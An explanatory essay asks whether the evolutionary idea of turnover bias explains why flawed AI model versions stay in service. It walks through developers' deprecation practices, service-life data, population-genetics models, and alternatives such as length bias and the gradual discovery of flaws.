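# Turnover bias and the persistence of flawed AI models

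## What it means for a flawed AI model to persist

Turnover bias is the idea from evolutionary theory that types that reproduce slowly can become common, without being better at anything, because they generate fewer mutants, and so fewer potential replacements, per unit of time. It might also explain why people go on using older AI models with publicly known defects, even though developers release new models every few months. The older models may stay because so little comes along to replace them. Other explanations are possible, and each points to a different remedy: switching may be expensive, users may like the older models, the defects may have taken a long time to come to light, or the replacements may have the same defects.

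### Versions, deployments and flaws

A language model generates text by running a prompt through its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. A *model version* is one fixed set of trained weights, usually identified by a name and a date. A popular name can cover several versions that are retired at different times. One example is GPT-4o, which the American developer OpenAI launched in May 2024. The August 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as the last day of gpt-4o-2024-05-13. According to the list that OpenAI published in November, the versions dated August and November 2024 will remain available until January 14, 2027. Another name, chatgpt-4o-latest, stopped working in February 2026.

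A *deployment* is one use of a model version in a particular product, organisation or device. The version it currently runs on is its *incumbent*. For example, if a travel agency builds a customer chatbot that sends every question to gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the chatbot is one deployment and that version is its incumbent. The term applies to a single deployment, not to the market as a whole, so a version can still be the incumbent at the travel agency long after everybody else has moved on. All the deployments in use at a given moment make up the *installed base*. Its size would be the most useful figure to know, but developers' lifecycle tables contain dates but no counts of deployments.

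A *known flaw* is a defect that the developer or the public has documented while the model is still in service. The wordiness of Gemini 3.5 Flash is a mild example. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21, 2026, it wrote that the new model resolved developers' complaints about this wordiness. The flaw was therefore known by that date, and Google kept the older model available to developers for another eleven weeks. More serious defects, such as a habit of flattering users, also count.

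How a developer can fix a flaw depends on where it lies. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company discovered in January 2026 that gpt-image-1.5, an image generator, was editing pictures at high fidelity even for customers who had asked for low. OpenAI fixed this for everyone under the same model name, which is possible when the fault lies in the software around a model. When the fault lies in the weights, the developer can hide it with filters or instructions, but removing it takes new weights and therefore a new model version. The flaw then goes away only as fast as deployments switch to that version.

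### Three things that can persist

People who complain that a flawed model is "still around" may mean that its weights are in service, that people are using it, or that its flaw still appears. More often than one might expect, only some of these are true.

A model can stay in service with few users. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire a group of older models "with declining usage" and kept them running for another six to twelve months. A model's weights can also exist without being in service. In its own list, *Model deprecations*, Claude's developer Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and says it hopes to make past models public again some day. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retirement almost never means deletion, and that some models keep running behind the scenes after they disappear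 from a consumer app. A model harms nobody while it is in storage, so storage doesn't count as persistence here.

People can use a model only while it is in service, but they may still want it after it is withdrawn. OpenAI learned this when users of GPT-4o fought its withdrawal despite its well-documented flattery. A flaw is harder to track than a model's service or use. If a developer trains a new model on an old model's outputs, or on the same faulty data, every deployment can switch to the new model on schedule and still have the flaw. Someone who counts only the old versions in service would miss this and record a success.

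### Who can end a model's service

Most of the best-known models run on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers use such a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A travel agency that uses GPT-4o this way, for example, never holds the model's weights. It can stop using the model at any time, but it cannot keep using it after OpenAI turns it off. The developer can therefore end service for all customers whenever it chooses.

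A model can remain available after its developer retires it, because other companies may also host it under agreements with the developer, and some of them set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platform on April 20, 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives August 23 as the shutdown date for the same model, so existing customers there had four more months. At OpenAI, a model that has been shut down accepts no requests through the standard API, but the company says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using it.

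Unlike a hosted model, a flawed open-weight model can stay in use after its developer withdraws it, because anyone can download, copy and run the published weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. If someone found a serious flaw in either, OpenAI could take down its own download page and advise people to stop using the model, but it could not recall copies held by others. endoflife.date, a site that tracks the end of support for software, lists both models as supported with no end date. Such an entry gives some indication of how long people can use a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it shows only how long the developer will support it.

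The remaining setting is the regulated or long-lived product with a model inside it: a medical scanner, say, or a car. Here the manufacturer picks the version, often years before the product reaches the end of its life. Control is split. The manufacturer can issue an update or a recall, the owner can switch the machine off, and a regulator may have the power to order the product off the market. But if the regulator approved the product with one particular version inside, a better version may need an approval of its own, which gives the manufacturer a reason to leave a mediocre model alone. (A product that merely sends requests to a hosted model belongs, for this purpose, with the hosted models. When the developer turns off the model, the product has to change or stop working.)

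### From active to shut down

OpenAI sorts its hosted models into three states. An *active* model is available and has no announced shutdown date. A *deprecated* model has a shutdown date but works normally until then. A *shutdown* model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. *Retirement* means the shutdown of a model version. Anthropic uses almost the same scheme but adds a "legacy" state, between active and deprecated, for models that will get no more updates.

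GPT-5 is an example of this sequence. OpenAI launched gpt-5-2025-08-07 on August 7, 2025, and deprecated it on June 11, 2026, with shutdown set for December 11. That is the six months' notice OpenAI gives for most models, and it means that GPT-5 is deprecated but fully usable for about the last third of its service. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers who followed the August advice are now using a model that OpenAI no longer recommends to people leaving GPT-5.

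Whether a customer has to do anything depends on the model name in their code. A *pinned* name always refers to the same version, while a moving name, or alias, refers to whatever version the developer currently assigns to it. In 2023, OpenAI explained that it offered both because a new version can be better on most measures but worse at some tasks, so customers may want to keep the one they tested. A user quotes this explanation in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

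When a developer reassigns a moving name, every deployment that uses the name switches to a different model without any change to the customer's code. In January 2026, OpenAI reassigned the name gpt-realtime-mini, which belongs to a voice model, from an October version to a December one. Customers could still pin the October version, which remained in service until July.

However, moving names aren't always updated. In 2023, OpenAI described plain "gpt-4" as a pointer to the latest version. Three years later, OpenAI's list of aliases still had it pointing to gpt-4-0613, from June 2023. A customer who chose the moving name to stay current was using the same version as one who had pinned gpt-4-0613.

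Google, by contrast, has recently begun redirecting version-specific model names to newer models. Since October 8, 2026, its Gemini API has automatically sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The old version is no longer available there, but requests for it still succeed. A deployment that would have broken under OpenAI's or Anthropic's practice instead switches to the new model, whether or not its owner has tested it.

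### How long hosted models serve

The table gives the service lives of eight hosted versions, counted from launch to the day the developer's own API stopped, or will stop, serving them.

| Model version | Start of service | End of service | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 1,228 | 40.3 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 893 | 29.3 |
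| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | March 7, 2024 (date in name) | April 20, 2026 | 774 | 25.4 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 604 | 19.8 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 491 | 16.1 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 481 | 15.8 |
| claude-opus-4-20250514 | May 14, 2025 (date in name) | June 15, 2026 | 397 | 13.0 |
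| gemini-3.7-flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 (rerouted) | 56 | 1.8 |

Most of these dates come from the developers' lists and release notes, and the launch date of Gemini 2.0 Flash comes from Google Cloud. The two October shutdowns had not yet happened when OpenAI published its August list. The November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes either version, and endoflife.date lists GPT-4 as shut down on the planned day.

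The Claude figures are slightly too long because Anthropic's list has no launch dates, so they are counted from the date in each model's name, which can be earlier than the launch. Anthropic promises not to retire each of its current models before a stated date, which appears to be the first anniversary of the model's launch. For claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 that date was October 15, 2026, which suggests the model launched two weeks after the date in its name. An error of that size doesn't affect the comparison.

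The longest service life in the table is about 22 times the shortest. Older models in the table served for years and newer ones for months, mostly because the table includes only retired models. A model released in 2025 cannot have completed forty months of service by the end of 2026, so the only recent models on such a list are those with short service lives. Short service lives aren't new, either. Google Cloud retired gemini-1.5-pro-001 in May 2025, exactly one year after its release.

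The speed of replacement at the very bottom of the table does look new, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is not the only case. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, calling it its most capable model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, after 63 days. How long a model stays available also depends on the host. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model on November 16, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had begun to reroute requests for it.

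Announced retirement dates need some caution too, because developers often state only the earliest possible date. In June 2023, OpenAI said it would retire gpt-4-0314, the original GPT-4, in June 2024 at the earliest. It did so in March 2026.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for turnover bias as an explanation of flawed models goes like this:

1. Replacement rates differ. In a given period, some model versions have fewer potential replacements than others.
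2. Selection does not offset the difference. The preference of developers and users for better models is too weak to remove the versions that have few potential replacements.
3. Long-lived models therefore accumulate, and make up a large share of the installed base.
4. The long-lived models are the flawed ones.
5. Flaws therefore persist.

The table does not prove step 1, which needs a difference in how often candidates for replacement arise. The table shows service lives, which are the outcome the argument is supposed to explain, and using long service to explain long service would be circular. gpt-4-0613 is also a difficult case for step 1 because it had several candidate replacements. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, GPT-4o six months later, GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. gpt-4-0613 remained in service through all of these releases, so something other than a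 lack of successors kept it there.

Step 2 fits biology, where theorists often begin from *selective neutrality*, the condition in which no type has an advantage and chance decides which one spreads. It is much less obvious that anyone picks an AI model by chance. Biology does not support step 4, because turnover bias concerns how quickly types reproduce, and a slow type may be excellent. The link between long use and flaws has to come from facts about AI models, and old models may merely have more *known* flaws because people have had longer to look for them.

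Even if all four steps hold, accumulation could explain only why flawed versions remain in service and in use. A flaw that reappears in each new model would persist however quickly the versions changed, so accumulation could not explain it.

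## How turnover bias works in evolutionary biology

Pacific salmon breed once and die, while oaks breed year after year. Biologists describe the difference with *generation time*, the average time between the birth of parents and the birth of their offspring. They usually explain long generation times by some benefit. For example, an oak that breeds over many years can still leave offspring if one year is bad. Verin, Bourg and colleagues (2015) showed in *The biased evolution of generation time* that long generation times can also become common without any benefit, and named the cause turnover bias.

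### A model in which no type is better

To isolate the effect, Verin and colleagues built a model in which types differ in generation time but not in reproductive success. Each adult survives from one breeding season to the next with probability α, so on average it breeds in 1/(1 − α) seasons. An adult with α = 0 breeds once and dies, while one with α = 0.9 breeds in ten seasons on average.

An adult lays F(1 − α) eggs per season on average, where F is the same for every type. Over its 1/(1 − α) seasons, it lays F(1 − α) × 1/(1 − α) = F eggs, so every type lays the same number over its life. If F is 5, an adult with α = 0 lays five eggs in its only season, and one with α = 0.9 averages half an egg per season for ten seasons.

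Resources are limited. The more eggs the adults lay in total, the smaller the fraction that survives, until each adult leaves on average one adult successor. Fast breeding is an advantage while a population is growing. If every adult left two surviving offspring, a type that did so in one season would soon outnumber a type that took ten. Once the population stops growing, breeding faster no longer gives this advantage.

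The model confirms that the types are then equally good. Take a single mutant, an individual whose survival probability α_m differs from that of the population around it. The factor λ by which its descendants multiply each season satisfies

(λ − 1)(λ + 1 − α_m) = 0.

The two solutions are 1 and α_m − 1. The larger one determines the long-run growth, and it is 1 for every possible α_m. On average, the mutant's descendants neither increase nor decrease in number, whichever type they compete with, so the types are selectively neutral.

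### Why populations are mostly slow

The types differ in how many mutants they produce. In a stable population, a fraction 1 − α of the adults dies each season, and an equal number of young adults replace them. Only these newcomers can carry new mutations, because surviving adults don't change type. Each newcomer is a mutant with probability μ.

Most mutants leave no lasting descendants. A few reach *fixation*, the point at which a new type has replaced all others in a population. Verin and colleagues assume that every mutant has the same probability ε of reaching fixation. In a population of N individuals, ε is about 1/N, because without selection every individual's descendants are equally likely to eventually take over.

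The model arranges the types in order of α, and a mutation moves a type one step up or one step down with equal probability. The chance of moving to a particular neighbouring type in a season is therefore

(1 − α) × (μ/2) × ε.

This formula counts the offspring of a single adult. N adults have N times as many, which speeds up all the moves equally and doesn't change their relative rates.

The formula uses the α of the population's current type and doesn't include the type it might change to. A population of slow breeders therefore changes type less often than one of fast breeders, although slow and fast mutants have equal chances once they exist.

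Over a long period, a population must move from one type to its neighbour as often as it moves back. If T₁ and T₂ are the shares of time that it spends in the two types, this means that

T₁(1 − α₁) = T₂(1 − α₂),

with μ/2 and ε cancelling because they appear on both sides. The share of time in each type is thus proportional to 1/(1 − α), which is also the average number of seasons in which an adult of that type breeds.

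Suppose there are only two types, one-season breeders (α = 0) and a slow type (α = 0.9), and each mutation turns one into the other. If μ is 0.001, a population of one-season breeders changes type once every 1,000 seasons on average. (It produces N × 0.001 mutants per season, each with a 1/N chance of fixation, so N cancels.) A population of the slow type produces a tenth as many mutants and changes type once every 10,000 seasons. Over the long run, the slow type is therefore present for 10,000 of every 11,000 seasons, or 10/11 of the time.

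In this example, takeovers by the slow type and the fast type alternate, so each type wins half of them, but the slow type stays ten times as long after each win. A biologist who surveyed many such populations on one day would therefore find the slow type in about ten out of eleven. This is an example of length bias, the over-representation of long-lived items in any count taken at a single moment.

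### A hundred types, and simulated populations

Verin and colleagues applied the formula to 100 types, with α running from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. A population spends about 86% of the time with α above 0.5, although only 49 of the 100 types are in that range. It spends less than 0.2% of the time with α = 0. The ten slowest types together account for 56% of the time.

The preprint gives the share for α from 0 to 0.1 as "about 1%", but its own formula gives about 2.2%. The correction doesn't affect the argument. The percentages also depend on which types are possible, which is a bigger reason to treat them with care. If the slowest possible type had α = 0.9 instead of 0.99, the share of time above 0.5 would fall from 86% to 70%.

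The calculation also assumes that mutations are so rare that a population almost always contains a single type. The researchers dropped this assumption by simulating populations in which many types could coexist and each mutation changed α by a small random amount. All individuals began with α = 0.5. After 100,000 seasons, the populations had spread over a wide range of values, with an average above 0.5. After two million seasons, most were close to the maximum of 0.99. The preprint gives the number of simulated populations as 400 in the main text and 100 in the methods section, but a shift this large would be clear with either.

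The researchers got the same result when they varied how long individuals took to mature instead of how long adults lived. Like a long adulthood, a long childhood reduces the number of births per season, so it has the same effect on the supply of mutants.

The simulated populations varied in size, which could have favoured slow types for a different reason. Fast breeders do better while a population is growing and slow breeders while it is shrinking, and the two advantages may not cancel exactly. Verin and colleagues therefore ran another set of simulations with the size fixed at 1,000. The results were very similar.

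They also considered whether higher mutation rates in long-lived parents could cancel the bias. In many species, older parents pass on more mutations, partly because the cells that produce their eggs or sperm have divided more often. With enough extra mutations per offspring, long-lived parents would produce as many mutants per season as short-lived ones. For α = 0.9, this would require a mutation rate ten times as high as for α = 0. In a model of cell division, the rate rose by only 11% if an individual produces a million eggs or sperm in its lifetime, and by 23% if it produces a thousand. The slow type would still have an eightfold or ninefold advantage.

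### How little selection it takes to cancel the bias

These results all depend on neutrality, and turnover bias is weak once one type is better than another. If the fast type (α₁) has an advantage s in reproductive success over the slow type (α₂), its mutants have a higher probability of fixation, ε₁, than under neutrality, and the slow type's mutants have a lower one, ε₂.

A change from slow to fast needs a mutant to arise in a slow population and then fix, so its rate is proportional to (1 − α₂)ε₁. The rate of the reverse change is proportional to (1 − α₁)ε₂. The bias disappears when the two are equal:

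(1 − α₂)ε₁ = (1 − α₁)ε₂.

(The preprint prints this equation with ε₁ and ε₂ swapped, but the solution that it gives is the correct one.) The standard formulas for the two probabilities are

ε₁ = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)) and ε₂ = (1 − e^(2s)) / (1 − e^(2Ns)).

Dividing the first by the second gives ε₁/ε₂ = e^(2s(N−1)). At the balance point, this ratio must equal (1 − α₁)/(1 − α₂), and taking logarithms gives the advantage that cancels the bias:

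s = [ln(1 − α₁) − ln(1 − α₂)] / [2(N − 1)].

In a population of 1,000 with α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 0.9, s is about 0.0012, so an advantage of about 0.12% offsets a tenfold difference in turnover.

Selection is so much stronger because population size appears in the exponent. With N = 1,000, an advantage of 1% makes a fast mutant e^(19.98), or roughly 5 × 10⁸, times as likely to fix as a slow one. The difference in turnover favours the slow type by a factor of ten at any population size. The table applies the same formulas to other sizes, again with α = 0 for the fast type and α = 0.9 for the slow one.

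| Population size | Advantage that cancels the bias | How much a 1% advantage favours fixation of the fast type | Time in the slow type despite that 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8% | 1.2 times | 89% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 7.2 times | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 5 × 10⁸ times | 0.000002% |
| 10,000 | 0.012% | 7 × 10⁸⁶ times | practically none |

A population of 100 still has the slow type more than half the time, even though the fast type is 1% better. In a population of 1,000, the slow type almost disappears.

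Verin and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated many types at once. They changed the number of eggs per season from F(1 − α) to F(1 − α)^S, where S above 1 penalises long life. With S = 1.1, an adult with α = 0.9 lays about 21% fewer eggs over its life than one with α = 0. As soon as S rose above 1, the largest populations they tried evolved to breed once and die. In smaller populations, α fell only gradually as S increased, reflecting a compromise between selection and turnover bias.

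How often turnover bias matters in nature depends on how often slow and fast types are almost equally good, and nobody knows how often that is. To find out for a given species, biologists would need to know the exact shape of its trade-off between long life and number of offspring. They have seldom measured this, because it takes far more data than showing that a trade-off exists. Turnover bias also takes a long time to appear, because it requires many neutral takeovers, each of which took thousands of seasons in the two-type example. Verin and colleagues therefore expect to see it in comparisons across large groups of species, but are less sure that it matters within a single population.

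### Slow types also fluctuate less

Turnover bias affects how often mutants arise. Other researchers have shown that, once they arise, fast mutants have a slightly lower chance of fixation than slow ones, even without selection. Births and deaths happen partly by chance, so a type with more of both fluctuates more in number, and these fluctuations reduce its chance of taking over. The calculations above leave out this effect and assume that slow and fast mutants have the same chance of fixation without selection.

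Bhat and Guttal (2025), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics for Finite Populations and the Noise-Induced Reversal of Selection*, explain why fluctuations in a type's numbers put it at a disadvantage even when gains and losses are equally likely. Suppose two types have 100 individuals each. If one gains 20, its share of the population rises from 50% to 54.5%. If it loses 20, its share falls to 44.4%. The loss lowers its share by 5.6 percentage points, while the gain raises it by only 4.5, because the total population also grows when the type gains and shrinks when it loses. With swings of 5, the difference between loss and gain is less than a tenth of a point. The type with the smaller swings therefore tends to increase its share.

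For two types, Bhat and Guttal find that the expected change in the share p of type 1 is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [s + (t₂ − t₁)/N],

where s is the advantage of type 1 in growth rate and t₁ and t₂ are the turnover rates, meaning births plus deaths per individual. A lower turnover rate helps in the same way as a growth advantage, but its effect is divided by the size of the population. Suppose type 1's death rate is higher by 0.5 and its birth rate is higher by slightly more than that, so that ordinary selection favours it. In a population of 100, chance fluctuations reverse the direction of selection if the growth advantage is below about 1%. In a population of 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

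The effect on fixation has a simple formula, which Komarova and Wodarz (2025), in *Population structure reverses selection of variants with proportionally scaled birth and death rates*, take from earlier work. If a mutant's birth and death rates are both τ times those of the rest of the population, its probability of fixation is

(1/N) × 2/(τ + 1).

When τ is 1, a mutant's chance of fixing is the neutral value, 1/N. A mutant with ten times the usual turnover has 0.18 times the neutral chance, and one with a tenth of the usual turnover has 1.8 times. A slow mutant in a fast population is therefore ten times as likely to fix as a fast mutant in a slow population.

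This tenfold difference is in addition to turnover bias. If a fast population also produces ten times as many mutants, it changes to the slow type 100 times as readily as a slow population changes to the fast type. The slow type would then be present 100/101 of the time instead of 10/11.

By 2016 the fixation effect was familiar enough that *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* mentions it only to set it aside and study another source of chance fluctuations. There is less agreement about what causes the fixation effect than about how large it is. Bhat and Guttal's explanation requires the total population to vary, because if the total stays fixed, a gain of 20 raises a type's share by exactly as much as a loss of 20 lowers it. Yet Komarova and Wodarz point out that the formula also holds exactly in a model with a fixed total, the death-birth Moran process,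 where one individual dies at each step and a survivor's offspring replaces it. The dead individual cannot compete to fill its own place. Since fast individuals breed faster, each death among them removes a stronger competitor than a death among slow ones, which puts the fast type at a slight disadvantage.

Kuosmanen, Sarkka and Mustonen (2025), in *Turnover shapes evolution of birth and death rates*, also start from individual births and deaths, and they too conclude that mutants with low turnover take over more often. They call this "turnover bias" and attribute it to the lower volatility of slow types, whereas Verin and colleagues used the name for the smaller supply of mutants. In their theory, the pace of life can evolve to be slower or faster, depending on what limits the population and which mutations are available.

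Bhat and Guttal show that natural selection raises a population's average turnover rate if individuals differ more in their birth rates than in their death rates, because the fastest-growing types are then mostly those with high birth rates. Chance fluctuations always push the average turnover rate down, but this effect is weaker in larger populations.

### Why small groups strengthen the effect

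In a single large population, even a small reproductive advantage outweighs the benefit of low turnover. Komarova and Wodarz found that this changes if the population is split into many small groups with little migration between them. In their main simulations, each group has room for 20 individuals, and one newborn in 10,000 moves to another group.

Since migration is rare, nearly every group contains only one type at a time. A group's type changes when a migrant arrives from a group of the other type and its descendants take over. How often fast groups convert slow ones depends on how many migrants they send and how likely each migrant is to succeed. If the fast type has τ times the turnover, its groups send τ times as many migrants. But the fast type's numbers fluctuate more, so each fast migrant has a smaller chance of success.

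In large groups, a fast migrant is 1/τ times as likely to succeed as a slow one. Fast groups produce more migrants, which exactly offsets their lower chance of success, so neither type has an advantage. In small groups, a fast migrant's relative chance is lower than 1/τ, so fast groups convert slow groups slightly less often than slow groups convert fast ones.

The disadvantage accumulates over many groups. Let R be the rate at which fast groups convert slow ones, divided by the rate of the reverse. If one of D groups is fast and the rest are slow, the probability that the fast type eventually takes over every group is

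(1 − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R^D).

Suppose R is 0.9. With ten groups, the fast type has a 6% chance of taking over, compared with 10% if the types were neutral. With 100 groups, its chance is about 0.0003%, compared with 1%. For a slow group among fast ones, R is 1/0.9, and the chances are 15% with ten groups and 10% with 100. As groups are added, the slow type's chance levels off near 10% and the fast type's falls toward zero, just as they would if the slow type were truly advantageous and the fast type truly disadvantageous.

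Turnover bias can reverse ordinary selection. Komarova and Wodarz simulated a mutant that produced 1% more offspring over its lifetime than the original type but had five times the turnover. It failed to spread and survived at low numbers only because new mutations kept reintroducing it. A mutant with a fifth of the original type's turnover took over despite producing 1% fewer offspring. Such reversals disappear as a single population grows, but in a population made up of small groups they become stronger as more groups are added.

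This result requires birth rates to fall as a group becomes crowded, and it was weaker in simulations where individuals lived on a grid and placed their offspring next to themselves. It comes entirely from mathematics and simulation, without data from real populations.

Migration and mutation also differ in which type produces the potential replacements. In the model of Verin and colleagues, mutants are the offspring of the type they may replace, so a fast type produces many potential replacements for itself. In the model of Komarova and Wodarz, migrants come from groups of the competing type, so a fast type sends many potential replacements to its rivals. A low birth rate therefore protects a type from replacement only if its potential replacements are its own offspring, which may not be true of AI models.

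### When fast types do better

Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about types with equal lifetime reproduction. In their model, every newborn needs a free nest site to survive, and sites become free when adults die. A type with death rate d produces L newborns per adult death, which is also the number of newborns that an average adult produces in its lifetime. The growth rate of the type's share of the population is

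d × (L/L̄ − 1),

where L̄ is an average of L across the population that gives more weight to types with higher death rates.

If all types have the same L, this is zero and the types are neutral, as in the model of Verin and colleagues. If there are also some inferior types, so that the best types have an L 1% above the average, a best type with a death rate of 1 increases its share by 1% per unit of time, and one with a death rate of 0.1 by only 0.1%. Both displace the inferior types, but the fast type takes over more of their nest sites and keeps this gain after the inferior types have disappeared.

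A single episode of this kind doesn't eliminate the slow type. But if mutations keep introducing inferior types, the fast type gains each time, and the type with the highest turnover eventually dominates. Repeated population crashes have the same effect, because the fast type grows more quickly during each recovery.

Argasinski and Broom's equations leave out chance, so neither turnover bias nor the fixation effect can occur in them. They also don't specify which types produce the inferior mutants. This could matter because Verin and colleagues suggest that harmful mutations, the most common kind in a stable environment, might favour slow types, which produce fewer of them. Verin and colleagues didn't model this, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

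Environmental change makes the prediction even less certain. Verin and colleagues cite a model by Mitteldorf and Martins in which changing conditions favour fast types, because they produce more mutants per unit of time and so are likely to find a useful adaptation sooner. Other models favour long-lived types under changing conditions, because they spread their breeding over good and bad seasons. Verin and colleagues left this conflict unresolved. But if better mutants are possible and the environment favours them, the slow type takes longer to improve because it produces few mutants, a disadvantage that the neutral model leaves out.

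## Why models in service are older, and why older models have more known flaws

Turnover bias would leave many old models in service, but so would simpler effects that involve no mutants or competition. Using a large number of old, flawed models as evidence for turnover bias therefore requires an estimate of how many there would be without it.

### Length bias

Suppose that every month developers launch one model that will stay in service for 6 months and one that will stay for 36. After three years, 6 short-lived models and 36 long-lived ones are in service at any time. The long-lived models are half of all launches but 6/7 of the models in service (36 of 42). This is called length bias, and it occurs because a count could include each long-lived model in six times as many months.

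Epidemiologists have the same problem, because patients who survive longer are more likely to be alive when a survey takes place. In *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling*, Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson (2008) start from the standard rule that the prevalence of a disease equals the rate of new cases times the mean duration. They used this rule to estimate how often elderly Canadians develop dementia. A 1991 screening of 10,263 people had found 821 with dementia, but it could not include anyone who had developed dementia and died before the screening. By the same rule, the number of AI models in service equals the launches per month times the mean service life in months.

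Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data*, give the general formula, which comes from renewal theory, the mathematics of parts that wear out and their replacements. If p(t) describes how common a service life of t is among launched models, and μ is their mean service life, then among the models in service it is

t × p(t) / μ.

In the example, the mean service life is 21 months for all launched models but 31.7 months for those in service at a given time. Each of those models is equally likely to be at any point in its service life, so their mean age is half of 31.7 months, or about 15.9 months. About 71% of them are more than six months old.

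The effect is also noticeable with real service lives. The eight hosted versions whose dates appear earlier, from gpt-4-0613 to gemini-3.7-flash, served for 616 days on average. If developers launched models with these eight service lives at a steady rate, the average among those in service would be 793 days. Models like gpt-4-0613 would be a quarter of the total, and models like gemini-3.7-flash about 1%. (Eight hand-picked versions are no basis for an estimate of the real market.)

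These formulas assume a constant rate of launches, just as the medical versions assume a constant rate of new cases. Addona and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold for an infectious disease, and it may not hold for AI models either. If launches double every year, a larger share of the models in service are recent, and the long-lived models' share falls from 86% to 75%. It can't fall below half in this example, because each short-lived model is launched with a long-lived one that stays in service at least as long.

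In Verin and colleagues' model, some types last longer because they produce few mutants, but a long support contract would lead to the same length bias. The third step of the argument, that long-lived AI models make up a large share of the installed base, is therefore easy to accept but provides hardly any evidence for turnover bias.

### Things that last accumulate

Open-weight models have no fixed end of service, so they may keep accumulating. *Stability-based sorting* (Toman and Flegr, 2017) describes this as a general process in which stable things accumulate because unstable ones disappear or turn into something else. Unlike natural selection, this process doesn't require parents and offspring that resemble them. Toman and Flegr give the example of snow cover during a snowstorm, where the more durable snowflakes accumulate on the ground even though snowflakes don't descend from one another.

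Long-lived models can come to outnumber short-lived ones even if few new models are long-lived. Suppose developers launch ten models a year, of which nine stay in use for one year and one stays in use forever. After ten years, there are ten permanent models and nine temporary ones in use. After thirty years, there are thirty permanent models and still nine temporary ones. With length bias, the shares level off once launches have been steady for long enough, but here the permanent models' share keeps growing. The temporary models never disappear, because new ones keep arriving.

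Sorting is much less able than selection to produce anything new. Under selection, successful types leave more offspring, so the newcomers change, whereas in sorting the storm delivers the same mixture of snowflakes however many durable ones are already on the ground. Toman and Flegr make a partial exception for ideas, because people who create new ideas consider which old ones lasted. AI developers can do this too, so new models may come to resemble the old ones that lasted, but this would be the result of design, not sorting.

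*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) discusses whether "what lasts, lasts" explains anything, as part of a dispute about the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its environment together keep the Earth habitable. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle wants to count differential persistence (some things surviving longer than others) as a form of natural selection. Arthur and Wilkinson call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation" in its simplest form, but a useful null model, or baseline for judging other explanations. They think it has real explanatory power only if the survivors change while they persist.

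A model version's weights are fixed, so it can't pick up improvements that would help it last, as a living community might. For AI models, then, stability-based sorting is only the baseline. It predicts which models will be common once their service lives are known, but it doesn't explain why those service lives differ.

### Long-lived is not the same as flawed

Neither effect has anything to do with flaws so far. To see when it would, suppose that developers launch n models a month and that a share f of them have some flaw. Flawed models serve for Lf months on average and sound ones for Lg. By the rule for prevalence, n·f·Lf flawed models and n·(1 − f)·Lg sound ones are in service. The n cancels, and the flawed share of the models in service is

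f·Lf / [f·Lf + (1 − f)·Lg].

If flawed and sound models serve equally long, the service lives cancel too, and the share is f, whether all models serve for six months or for six years. Longer service increases the numbers of flawed and sound models in use at once by the same proportion.

The share rises only if flawed models stay in service longer than sound ones. With f = 20%, Lf = 24 months and Lg = 12 months, the share is 4.8/(4.8 + 9.6), or 33%. Flawed models would have to serve four times as long as sound ones to make up half of the total. If developers instead withdrew flawed models after 6 months, the share would fall to 11%.

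The formula gives the flawed share of the installed base only if flawed and sound versions have the same number of deployments each. If each flawed version had twice as many, the 33% would become 50%. A flaw that attracts users would therefore raise the flawed share by adding deployments, and raise it further if those users are slow to leave.

This also assumes that f stays constant. If developers are getting better at avoiding a flaw, older launches have it more often, so longer service raises the share of models in service with the flaw even when Lf and Lg are equal. Suppose the flawed share of new launches fell steadily from 40% three years ago to 10% today. If every model served for 12 months, 15% of those in service would have the flaw, which is the average for the past year's launches. If every model served for 36 months, 25% would have it.

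The fourth step of the argument, that the long-lived models are the flawed ones, thus doesn't follow from turnover bias alone. It also requires either that people keep flawed models for longer, perhaps because switching is expensive, or that new models have fewer flaws than old ones did.

### Flaws take time to find

Many people would say that the fourth step is obviously true, because the old models are the ones with long lists of documented problems. But such a list contains only the flaws that somebody has found. If people discover each flaw at a constant rate r, the share they have found after t months is

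1 − e^(−rt).

If people find a model's remaining flaws at a rate of 5% a month, they will have found 26% of its flaws after 6 months and 83% after 36. Of two models with 20 flaws each, a six-month-old one would have about 5 known flaws and a three-year-old one about 17. The newer model would look much better, although about 15 of its flaws would still be undiscovered. Even if the newer model had 30 flaws and the older one only 10, each would have about 8 known flaws.

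Length bias and discovery reinforce each other. In the example with equal numbers of 6-month and 36-month launches, the 36-month models are 86% of those in service. If all the models have equally many flaws and people discover 5% a month, the 36-month models have 96% of the known flaws. So nearly all known flaws would belong to long-lived models even if those models were no worse than others and nobody kept a model because of its flaws.

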